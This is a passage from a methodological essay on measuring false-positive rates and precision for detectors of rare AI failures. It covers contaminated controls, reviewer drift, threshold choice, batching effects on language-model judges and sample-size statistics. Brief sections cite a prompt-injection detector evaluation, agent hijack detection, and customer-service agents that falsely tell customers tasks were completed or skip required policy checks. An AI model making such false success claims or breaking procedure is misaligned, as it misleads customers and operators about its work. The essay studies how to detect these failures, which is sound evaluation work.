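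The four failures that the detector missed remain unnoticed among the controls. They barely affect the false-positive rate, because they add only four to a denominator of nearly 20,000. They matter much more for other estimates from the same review. A builder who assumed that the 16 confirmed failures were the only ones would conclude that the detector catches every failure and that the base rate is 0.08%.

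A bigger threat to the false-positive estimate is that reviewers who know the detector flagged a conversation may look for a reason to uphold the flag. Wrongly upholding three of the ten false alarms would lower the estimate from 0.05% to 0.035%, while wrongly dismissing three of the 16 real failures would raise it to 0.065%.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports a small review of controls flagged by its own prompt-injection detector. The detector flagged 178 of 1,521 records labelled benign (11.7%), counting referrals to a human as flags. A simpler rule-based version had not flagged 143 of these, and the review covered eight drawn at random from that group. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One explicitly asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, so the detector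 had correctly flagged a mislabelled record. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the corpus's labels were never meant to cover.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş rightly say that eight records can't give an error rate. One wrong label in eight is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. If one in eight were wrong across all 143 records, about 18 labels would be wrong, and correcting them would lower the false-positive rate only from 11.7% to about 10.6%. The same label errors would matter far more for a detector that flagged 0.1% of the benign records.

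The corpus's labels come from its source collections and templates, and nobody annotated the records independently. About half of the benign records are copies of other benign records inserted into fixed text. Each copy keeps the original's label, so one wrong label can count several times.

Blinding reduces the detector's influence on the reviewer. The builder mixes the flagged controls with unflagged ones, shuffles them, and doesn't tell the reviewer which are which or how many there are of each. Adding 74 unflagged controls to the 26 flagged ones would make a batch of 100, which would take about eight hours to review. If the 74 were chosen at random, most would be routine conversations such as recipe requests, and the reviewer could easily guess which ones the detector had flagged. Conversations that scored just below the threshold are harder to tell apart from the flagged ones. They are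 also more likely to contain missed failures, whereas a random 74 would have only about a 1.5% chance of including one of the four. Even with blinding, reviewers may form a view of how common failures are and judge accordingly.

Blinded reviewers can still be inaccurate. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They gave five admissions officers 100 essays in random order, from applicants with similar profiles. A commercial detector had classified 50 of the essays as AI-written and 50 as human. The officers rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written. Their ratings matched the detector's classification with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.70, and one officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. If reviewers like these decided whether each flag on a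 set of controls was correct, their mistakes could easily outnumber the detector's. Clinicians are probably much better at recognising a missed suicide risk, but a reviewer checking for confident wrong answers would have to look up the facts.

### Controls that someone has checked

A control is verified when there is evidence, not just a presumption, that it is free of the failure. The most direct way to get that evidence is to have a person read every control, whether or not the detector flagged it. Reading 5,000 controls at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours, and reviewers who caught 90% of the failures would still leave 10% of them among the controls.

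Reviewers who want a clean set may also discard every doubtful conversation. This lowers the measured false-positive rate, as dropping the hardest pairs would in a set like RankJudge. If reviewers dropped 200 of 20,000 controls as unclear, and those 200 included five of the ten that cause false alarms, the set would shrink by only 1% but the measured false-positive rate would fall by about half. A builder can avoid this by reporting the doubtful cases separately and calculating the rate with and without them.

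### Claims checked against a database

For some failures, a record of what happened can show that a conversation failed without anyone having to read it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers false success, in which an AI agent tells a customer it has completed a task, such as a refund, when it hasn't. The transcripts come from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each conversation, a program compares the final state of the company's database with the state the task required. It counted 8,146 of the 9,876 conversations as successes and 1,730 as failures.

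The 8,146 successes served as controls for the detectors. If one of them contains a confident statement such as "your refund has been processed", the statement is true because the database contains the refund. No reviewer could have established this from the transcript alone, and language-model judges could not do so reliably either. Advani tried five judges under several kinds of instruction, and none separated false successes from real ones with an area under the ROC curve above 0.65. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof that the work was done. If a builder used such a judge to clean a set of unlabelled controls, many false successes would probably remain.

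The database shows whether the task succeeded, but not what the agent said about it. To find the false claims among the 1,730 failures, Advani searched the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". This sorted the failures into 616 false successes, 753 honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had not finished, and 361 ambiguous cases. A person checked 200 labels from the first two groups and agreed with 91.5% of them.

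These labelling errors mainly affect the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate has another problem because the controls exclude honest failures and ambiguous cases. A detector might flag an honest failure because the conversation went badly, even though the agent never made a false claim. When Advani's detector was set to flag 10% of conversations, half of its flags were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5% on the successes. If it also flagged half of the 753 honest failures (an illustrative assumption), its false-positive rate across successes and honest failures combined would be about 9%.

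The mix also distorts the comparison between this detector and the best judge. Advani reports that at a flag rate of 10%, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the conversations could find only 22% of the false successes. Much of the gap therefore comes from the mix, although the detector also has the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.83 compared with 0.64.

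A recorded outcome also verifies only what the record covers. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on the forerunner of tau2-bench, in which 27% to 78% of the recorded successes broke procedural rules, for example by skipping a required policy check. The recorded successes are valid controls for a detector of false success, but too many of them contain failures to be good controls for a detector of broken procedures. Even if only 27% of the controls broke the rules, a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 22%. Most failures in chat leave no record at all. For example, no database shows whether an assistant should have noticed that a user was in danger.

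### Essays from before ChatGPT

A date can verify a control if the behaviour couldn't have occurred before it. Visokay and colleagues relied on this when they tested detectors of AI-written text on web pages from before 2022. Isley and colleagues did the same with admissions essays. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's application deadline, so they treated every essay from 2020 to 2022 as written by a person. The two commercial detectors they used, GPTZero and Pangram, flagged these shares:

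| Year | Essays, GPTZero | Applicants, GPTZero | Applicants, Pangram | Applicants, Pangram with "mixed" verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 11.9% |

The rates per applicant are higher because each applicant submitted at least five essays and was counted if any one of them was flagged. The last column also counts essays that Pangram judged to be partly AI-written.

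Every column is highest in 2022, the year closest to ChatGPT's release. The rise in GPTZero's rate could be chance, but the rise in the last column is too large for that. Some applicants may have used ChatGPT on the final day, or an earlier language model. Isley and colleagues assume that such use was negligible. By the contamination formula, one AI-written essay in 500 would account for GPTZero's whole rise from 0.1% to 0.3% per essay, if its true false-positive rate stayed at 0.1% and it caught nearly all AI-written essays. The applicants or their writing may also have changed. When Isley and colleagues left out one essay, whose question changed the following year, GPTZero's rate per applicant for 2022 fell from 1.4% to 0.8%.

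A builder could get a cleaner estimate by dropping controls from the last year before the behaviour became possible, but this would leave fewer controls. The remaining controls would also be older, and older text may differ from the text the detector is now used on. Dated controls also supply no positive cases. Isley and colleagues say they can't estimate how often the detectors miss AI writing, because they don't know which of the later applicants used it.

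Few conversational failures have a date before which they were impossible. An assistant couldn't email the wrong person before it could send email, so conversations from before then could serve as controls for that failure. But assistants have been able to miss a suicide risk or confidently state a falsehood for as long as people have talked to them. Older conversations would also contain replies from an older model, and a detector may behave differently on those.

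### Correcting the rate by arithmetic

A builder who knows the contamination rate can correct the false-positive rate without reading any controls. The method comes from research on positive-unlabelled learning, which deals with data where some cases are known positives and the rest have no labels, such as hospital and insurance records. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) point out that many diabetics have no diagnosis, so a researcher can't treat everyone without one as healthy. But published figures for the share of people who have diabetes are enough to correct for the undiagnosed cases.

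Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the formula for q given above and solve it for the false-positive rate:

f = (q − b·s) / (1 − b).

If the controls are a random sample of real traffic, precision is simpler still. The flagged share q is then the detector's flag rate in real use, and

precision = b·s / q.

In the example with 20,000 controls, this gives 0.08% / 0.13%, or about 62%, the correct figure.

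Known positives can be unreliable too. In *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019) allow for positives among the unlabelled cases and negatives among the supposed positives, and warn that uncorrected estimates can be "wildly inaccurate". In their worked example, half of the unlabelled cases are positive and a quarter of the supposed positives are not. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16% would then appear to have rates of 67% and 50%. Given the share of positives in each group, their formulas recover the true rates, along with accuracy, F1 and two other common measures.

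Uncorrected estimates usually make a detector look worse than it is. *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation of causal gene identification* explains that measured precision is too low whenever the positive labels are right and some unlabelled cases are positive. The sources disagree on whether this contamination can also change which detector looks best. Claesen and colleagues give an example in which allowing for 10% contamination reverses the ranking of two models by area under the ROC curve. That is hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' result that contamination changes the area by the same formula for every detector tested on the same data, which preserves their order. The danger is clearer for F1 and accuracy, because Ramola and colleagues found that the threshold that looks best on contaminated data is not the one that is actually best.

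All of this depends on knowing b, and a builder of a test for a rare failure seldom does. Suppose that the detector flags 0.13% of the controls and has a true-positive rate of 80%. Different assumptions about the contamination rate lead to very different results:

| Assumed contamination rate | Implied false-positive rate | Implied precision in real use |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 0.09% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 62% |
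| 0.15% | 0.01% | 92% |
| 0.2% | below zero | above 100% |

The flag counts rule out the last row and nothing else. Any contamination rate from zero to about 0.16% would fit them.

More data of the same kind can't show how many unlabelled controls are failures, because a conversation that looks like a failure may be harmless. The data do set an upper limit. If a certain kind of conversation makes up 10% of the known failures but only 0.02% of the controls, then at most 0.2% of the controls can be failures, even if every control of that kind is one. Jain and colleagues explain that going from this limit to an actual estimate takes a further assumption, called irreducibility. Loosely, it says that for some kind of conversation nearly every case is a failure, so the true share of failures is at the limit. A builder testing for missed suicide risk would have little reason to believe this, because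 a harmless conversation can resemble almost any failure of that type.

Correcting for contamination with a poor estimate of its rate can be worse than not correcting at all. Jain and colleagues' method improved the estimates overall in tests on 12 public datasets. But on one set of bank data, in which 9.5% of the unlabelled cases were positive, the uncorrected area under the ROC curve was off by 0.042 on average. Correcting it with the true contamination rate reduced the error to 0.007, while using an estimated rate increased it to 0.088 or more.

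The arithmetic also assumes that the detector catches hidden failures as often as known ones. Claesen and colleagues therefore require the known positives to be a random sample of all positives. Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, note that this condition often fails in medicine, where doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases. It probably fails for conversations too, because builders find failures through complaints and keyword searches, so the failures left among the controls are likely to be subtler.

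Suppose that the detector catches 80% of the known failures but only 40% of the failures hidden among the controls. If 0.1% of the controls are hidden failures (b) and the true false-positive rate is 0.05%, the detector would flag about 0.09% of the controls. A builder who subtracted b·s, using 80% as the detection rate s, would estimate a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the true rate. A reviewer who read the 18 flagged controls out of 20,000 would find eight failures and ten false positives, which gives the correct rate of 0.05% without requiring b or s.

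## Does the share of controls change what gets flagged?

The usual answer is no. If a detector scores each conversation separately against a fixed threshold, every control of a given kind has the same chance of a false alarm. Adding more controls of that kind therefore makes the estimated false-positive rate more precise but doesn't raise or lower it on average.

This argument fails if the builder tunes the threshold on the test set. It also fails if a human reviewer or language-model judge sees many conversations and the verdict on one depends on the others.

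### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Many builders pick the threshold that gives the fewest errors on their test set. Let p be the share of failures in the set, and let g₁(x) and g₀(x) be how common a score x is among failures and among controls. Flagging the conversations with score x is a mistake for the controls among them, whose share of the set is proportional to (1−p)·g₀(x). Leaving them unflagged is a mistake for the failures, whose share is proportional to p·g₁(x). Flagging therefore causes fewer errors when

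g₁(x) / g₀(x) > (1−p) / p.

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among failures divided by how common it is among controls. In a balanced set, the builder should flag any score that is more common among failures than among controls. If only 10% of the set are failures, the builder should flag a score only when it is more than nine times as common among failures.

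As an illustration, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for controls and on 2 for failures. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2x−2), and the threshold with the fewest errors is

t = 1 + ½ · ln((1−p)/p).

The last column below gives the precision that each threshold would have in real use at a base rate of 0.1%:

| Failures in the test set | Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Precision in real use |
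|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.0 | 15.9% | 84% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.8% | 46% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.05% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.0004% | 0.7% | 63% |

The detector gives any particular conversation the same score in all four rows, and its area under the ROC curve is always 0.92. Yet one builder would report a false-positive rate of 15.9% and another 1.8%, just because the second added more controls before choosing the threshold.

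The last row matches real use, but a detector that catches fewer than one failure in 100 is of little use to anyone. It comes out this way because the rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If they have different costs, and b is the base rate in real use, the builder should flag a conversation when

likelihood ratio > [(1−b)/b] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 0.1%, the right threshold is about 2.15, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% and a true-positive rate of 44%. The threshold from the balanced set would be right only if a miss were 999 times as bad. A builder who minimised errors on a balanced set adopted that ratio without choosing it, though it may be defensible for missed suicide risk.

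Picking the threshold with the highest F1 has the same problem, since F1 also depends on the mix of controls and failures. Setting the threshold to flag a chosen percentage of the controls avoids this. METR used 5% on MALT.

Reporting results on the same conversations used to choose the threshold also makes the detector look better than it is. As an extreme case, suppose the builder sets the threshold just above the highest score among 200 controls. The measured false-positive rate is zero. But the next control of the same kind has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring higher than all 200, so the real rate would average about 0.5%, or about 500 false alarms per 100,000 failure-free conversations.

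The remedy is to set the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did for TRACER. This avoids the inflated results that come from reusing the test set, but the share of controls still affects the threshold. Minimising errors on a balanced development set, for example, would still give a threshold of 1.0. The builder also has to weight the errors on that set by the real base rate and by how serious each kind of error is, or choose a false-positive rate directly.

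### People looking for rare things

Reviewers also have thresholds, though nobody sets them explicitly. These thresholds matter because reviewers usually decide which conversations count as failures and which flags were wrong.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people miss targets much more often when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

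Experts show the effect as well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the ordinary workflow than in the later session.

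Enriched test sets push reviewers toward false alarms. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which people raised more false alarms when 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. A reviewer who has just read 40 failures in a row may likewise be too quick to call the next conversation a failure. Few test sets for failure detectors are close to 98% failures, but a batch of flagged conversations could be mostly failures if the detector is good or the failure is common.

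But people can also become more willing to say yes as targets become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours between purple and blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% didn't change how they judged the dots.

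The effect persisted even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common, when they asked people to answer consistently, and when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

The last of the seven studies, in which 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, is the closest to reviewing conversations. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

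### Why rarity can push either way

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found both effects in the same task in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They showed people the same sort of coloured dots online and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the main change was in how much evidence they wanted before saying "blue".

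The researchers attribute the difference to what people track in each condition. People without feedback notice only that they are saying yes less often than before. They may suspect they have become too strict and compensate by saying yes to doubtful cases. Because nearly every case is now a non-target, people with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, and they become stricter.

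Knowing the base rate can have the same effect as feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews experiments in which people became stricter without any feedback because researchers had told them that targets were rare or they knew it from their work. In another study it reviews, three groups of radiologists read the same chest X-rays after being told different things about how common abnormalities were. Specificity fell and sensitivity did not change significantly. Since the images were identical, only the radiologists' expectations could have made the difference.

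The widening effect is less dependable than the strictness effect. It is strongest when there is no clear standard for the right answer, as with "blue" or "unethical". In three studies, people judged without feedback whether two photographs showed the same person. When targets were rare, people became more willing to say yes in one study and slightly more willing in another, but did not change significantly in the third. In the 2025 experiment on blood cells, medical experts and novices both became stricter with feedback, though the experts changed less, and neither group changed much without it.

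Reviewers of conversations rarely get feedback, and "the assistant should have noticed" is a looser standard than "there is a gun in the bag". If reviewers don't know how rare the failure is, the widening effect seems more likely. If they do know, they may well become too strict about what they flag. This is an extrapolation, because no experiment described here used conversations.

A shift in a reviewer's idea of what counts as a failure would change the measured false-positive rate even if the detector stayed the same. The rate falls when the reviewer's idea of a failure widens and they uphold some false alarms, and it rises when they become too strict and dismiss some correct flags.

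### Model judges that read conversations in batches

A language-model judge's verdict on one item could depend on the other items in its prompt, although its standards can't drift over a working day as a person's might. Builders often put many items in one prompt to avoid paying to repeat the same instructions in every request.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much a model's verdict on an item depends on the other items in the batch. Five open-weight models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, judged the same 2,000 social-media comments for harm and the same 2,000 student answers for correctness, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. Moving an item to a different random batch changed 11% to 22% of the yes-or-no decisions. Trivial changes, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions, changed at most 8.4%.

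Judging items in batches instead of one at a time changed the area under the ROC curve by between −0.033 and +0.010, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed most of the effect. The share of comments flagged as harmful sometimes changed much more, even though the definition of a harmful comment stayed the same. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it read them alone and 31% in batches, while its area under the curve rose slightly. Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%, and GLM-4 flagged 48% both ways. If a builder tested Gemma-4 in batches and then used it on single conversations, its false-positive rate would probably be higher in use than in the test.

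Larger models were somewhat more stable. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6% to 15% of decisions, and three of the four flagged noticeably fewer comments in batches. Proprietary models could be more or less sensitive than these. Decisions were also more stable on easier items. When the smaller models sorted reviews into positive and not positive, an easy task for them, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions. In a test of a suicide-risk judge, decisions on recipe requests would presumably be just as stable, while decisions on hard controls would be less so.

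These random batches all came from the same pool, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a batch contains more controls. It does suggest how the share of controls could matter. Xie and Alanwar stopped the models just before a verdict and replaced the models' earlier verdicts with those from another batch, without changing the texts. This changed 7% to 23% of the decisions. Replacing the neighbouring texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. In a batch that is nearly all controls, a judge will have written a long run of "no failure" verdicts before it reaches a doubtful case, and those verdicts could influence its decision. It is unclear whether they would make the judge stricter or more lenient.

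Other evidence on batching is mixed. Xie and Alanwar cite a study by Matter and colleagues in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches, a shift in the same direction as Gemma-4 and Granite. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports the opposite shift when a judge checks several criteria in one prompt, which is a different kind of batching. A small judge's true-positive rate rose and its specificity fell, while a larger judge changed much less. Extra material in the prompt doesn't always have much effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most safety judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples when the researchers added context, and changed them mainly on samples with less familiar wording.

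This evidence about the control share is indirect, because the results come from batching or added context, not from telling a judge that failures are rare or changing how many failures a batch contains. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that when most of the examples in a prompt carry the same label, the model is biased towards that label. That study is older than any model a builder would now use as a judge, and the bias may have shrunk since.

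A builder can test whether a particular judge is affected by being told how common the failure is. The judge reads the same 1,000 controls twice, with prompts that differ only in whether they describe the failure as rare or common. If it flags 10 controls under one wording and 25 under the other, the wording matters and has to match the one in real use. The same kind of test would have shown whether the Ash audit's judge was affected by the statement that Ash's own classifier had not detected a risk. To test the effect of examples in the prompt, the builder would vary how many of them are failures.

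### What blinding and separate prompts can remove

Giving a model judge one conversation per prompt completely removes the influence of the other conversations, provided that the judge keeps no memory between prompts. Many providers charge much less for instructions they have already processed and stored, which reduces the cost of repeating them in every prompt. Smaller batches are a poor compromise, because even with five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those on single items. Voting helps only a little, since the majority verdict from 15 random batches still differed from the single-item verdict for 8% to 18% of items.

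Single-item verdicts aren't always more accurate than batch verdicts. Where they differed from the majority verdict across 15 batches, the majority agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The better reason to judge controls one at a time is to match a detector that will judge conversations one at a time in real use. If the detector will read batches instead, the builder should test it on batches, and for a rare failure almost all the conversations in those batches should be failure-free. An enriched test set can supply such batches only if the builder spreads the failures very thinly.

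Judging each conversation in a separate prompt does not remove every effect of the mix. The instructions may still imply that failures are common, for instance by asking the judge to find the failure, and half of the examples in the prompt may be failures. The builder may also have revised the instructions on a set enriched with failures until the judge's verdicts looked right there. If the judge gives a score, a threshold chosen on a balanced set is still wrong when failures are rare.

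Human reviewers can't judge each conversation in isolation, so blinding can't entirely hide the share of controls from them. In most of the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues, participants knew only that the share of blue dots might vary, and their idea of blue still widened. Hiding the control share and giving no feedback recreates those conditions. Revealing the share risks the opposite error, so whatever reviewers are told may bias their judgments.

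Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest mixing in some cases with known answers and giving immediate feedback on those. Such remedies have had discouraging results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read every scan. A builder with a fixed number of reviewing hours may do better to use a second independent reader, although two readers who see the same mix could drift in the same direction.

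Giving all reviewers the same mix of conversations in random order helps keep a shift in standards from falling mainly on the controls or on one detector's flags. A builder can also check for drift by showing each reviewer the same 20 borderline conversations near the start and again near the end. If a reviewer calls five of them failures the first time and 11 the second, that reviewer's standards have changed, and their early and late labels are not comparable.

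## How many controls are needed, and how to divide a labelling budget

Even with well-chosen controls and consistent reviewers, a measured false-positive rate is partly a matter of chance. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of failure-free conversations and the builder tests it on n independent controls, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(f(1−f)/n).

The illustrative detector has a false-positive rate, f, of 1%. With 1,000 controls, the builder would expect ten false positives, and the estimate of f would have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes 4,000 controls.

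The standard error of the estimated false-positive rate f is roughly f divided by the square root of the expected number of false positives. That is 32% of f for ten false positives and 10% for 100. A detector with a lower false-positive rate therefore needs more controls to reach the same relative precision. Collecting 100 false positives takes about 10,000 controls at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 200,000 at 0.05%.

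### Intervals for small counts

The textbook 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated using the measured rate in place of f. It assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when false positives are few. With no false positives, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however small the test. With one, two or three, the lower end falls below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes both problems in evaluations of language models. In its simulations with 100 test items, the normal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Those simulations drew true values uniformly between 0 and 1, but the interval does worst near zero, where false-positive rates lie.

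More controls don't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the normal interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one false positive, which make up about 15% of the total. The upper end of their interval is 0.5006% with 591 controls and 0.4997% with 592, so after adding one control, none of these intervals contains the true rate.

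Two other intervals avoid the worst of this. The Wilson interval contains every rate f that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, calculating the standard error from f itself. The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly with binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which the detector would have only a 2.5% chance of producing so few false positives, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of producing so many. For 1,000 controls, the three methods give:

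| False positives | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 2 | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 10 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are often wider than necessary. The Ash audit's lower limit of 54.1%, from six positives out of six, matches this method; Wilson would give 61%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods by interval width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. Wilson and Jeffreys, a Bayesian method, scored best on simulated yes-or-no data, and the paper uses Wilson as its default.

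The Wilson interval has its own weakness when the true false-positive rate is very close to zero. If the true rate is 0.01% and there are 1,700 controls, the interval contains it only about 84% of the time, because a single false positive produces an interval that starts just above the true rate. The interval then overstates the false-positive rate, which is usually safer than understating it.

### The rule of three

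A detector with a false-positive rate of f gets through n independent controls without a false alarm with probability (1−f)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

(1−f)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1−f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small f, ln(1−f) is close to −f, so the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications, but only for series of more than 30 operations. The rule gives 0.3% for 1,000 controls, slightly below the 0.37% in the table above, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

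The next table shows the lowest precision compatible with each bound, at a base rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 80%. The hours are based on five minutes per control.

| Controls, none flagged | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Precision at least | Reading time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 7.4% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 44.5% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 88.9% | 2,500 hours |

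A clean result on 300 controls is therefore compatible with the illustrative detector, whose flags are wrong more than nine times in ten.

Few detectors will achieve the zero false positives assumed in the lower rows. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.05% has only about a 22% chance of producing none on 3,000 controls. A single false positive among the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.16% and lowers the guaranteed precision to about 34%. To bring the bound back to 0.1%, the builder would need about 4,700 controls with no more than that one false positive. If the controls are unlabelled, the builder has to read the flagged ones before counting false positives.

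Abbasi and colleagues report that their word-count detector flagged none of 825 runs without a hijack in AgentDrift's test data. They give an upper bound of 0.4% on its false-positive rate and a lower bound of 77.1% on its precision if 2% of runs are hijacked. If only 0.1% of runs were hijacked, the same counts would give a lower bound on precision of about one genuine flag in seven.

Choosing between two detectors can take more controls than checking one. Suppose their false-positive rates are 1% and 0.5%. If the builder tests them on separate sets of controls, each detector needs about 4,700 controls for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. Testing both on the same controls helps because the false alarms they share cancel out, an advantage Bowyer and colleagues describe for paired comparisons generally. In the best case, where the worse detector also raises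 every false alarm that the better one does, about 1,600 controls are enough for both.

### Controls and positives under one budget

With a fixed labelling budget, each conversation labelled as a control leaves one fewer label for a possible positive case. *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy* notes that medical researchers commonly take equal numbers of each. That can be the best choice for testing whether a marker is associated with a disease, but it may not be for estimating how accurately the marker classifies people. Steinberg, Fine and Chappell (2008), in *Sample size for positive and negative predictive value in diagnostic research*, address the case where the aim is a precise estimate.

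An approximate answer follows from the odds form of the precision formula. At a given base rate, precision depends only on s/f, the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. With n0 controls and n1 positives, the variance of the logarithm of the measured ratio is approximately

(1−f)/(n0·f) + (1−s)/(n1·s).

Each term is the square of one rate's relative standard error. If the total number of conversations is fixed, converting a positive into a control helps as long as the first term falls by more than the second rises. The two changes balance when (1−f)/(n0²·f) equals (1−s)/(n1²·s), which gives

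n0/n1 = √[ ((1−f)/f) / ((1−s)/s) ].

The quantity under the square root is the diagnostic odds ratio. For the illustrative detector it is 396, so the best split is about 20 controls per positive. The next table compares ways of dividing 2,100 conversations. The third column gives the factor within which the test determines s/f at 95% confidence, and the last column gives the resulting range for precision at a base rate of 0.1%.

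| Controls | Positives | Factor | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,050 | 1,050 | 1.83 | 4.2% to 12.8% |
| 1,680 | 420 | 1.61 | 4.7% to 11.4% |
| 1,900 | 200 | 1.57 | 4.8% to 11.2% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.56 | 4.9% to 11.1% |
| 2,050 | 50 | 1.57 | 4.8% to 11.2% |

The best split narrows the range only moderately compared with an even one. The saving in labels is larger, because an even split would need about 3,800 conversations to do as well. To use the formula, the builder has to guess f and s before the test has measured them, but rough guesses are good enough because anything from 10 to 40 controls per positive gives almost the same result.

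The approximation is unreliable when the test is likely to produce very few false positives. For a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the formula gives about 89 controls per positive, or 2,077 controls and 23 positives. The builder would then expect about one false positive, and about a third of the time there would be none, making the measured s/f infinite. A reasonable minimum is enough controls to expect about ten false positives, which at this rate means 20,000. A builder who can't label that many can instead calculate an upper limit for f and report the lowest precision compatible with it.

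Steinberg warns on a 2006 web page that the formulas for medical tests also rely on large-sample approximations, and offers software for checking them by simulation. The builder assumes values for s and f, simulates thousands of test results, and counts how often the interval contains the correct precision.

### When labels differ in cost

Positives usually cost more than controls because someone has to find them. If a control costs c0 and a positive costs c1, the best split becomes

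n0/n1 = √[ ((1−f)/f) / ((1−s)/s) × (c1/c0) ].

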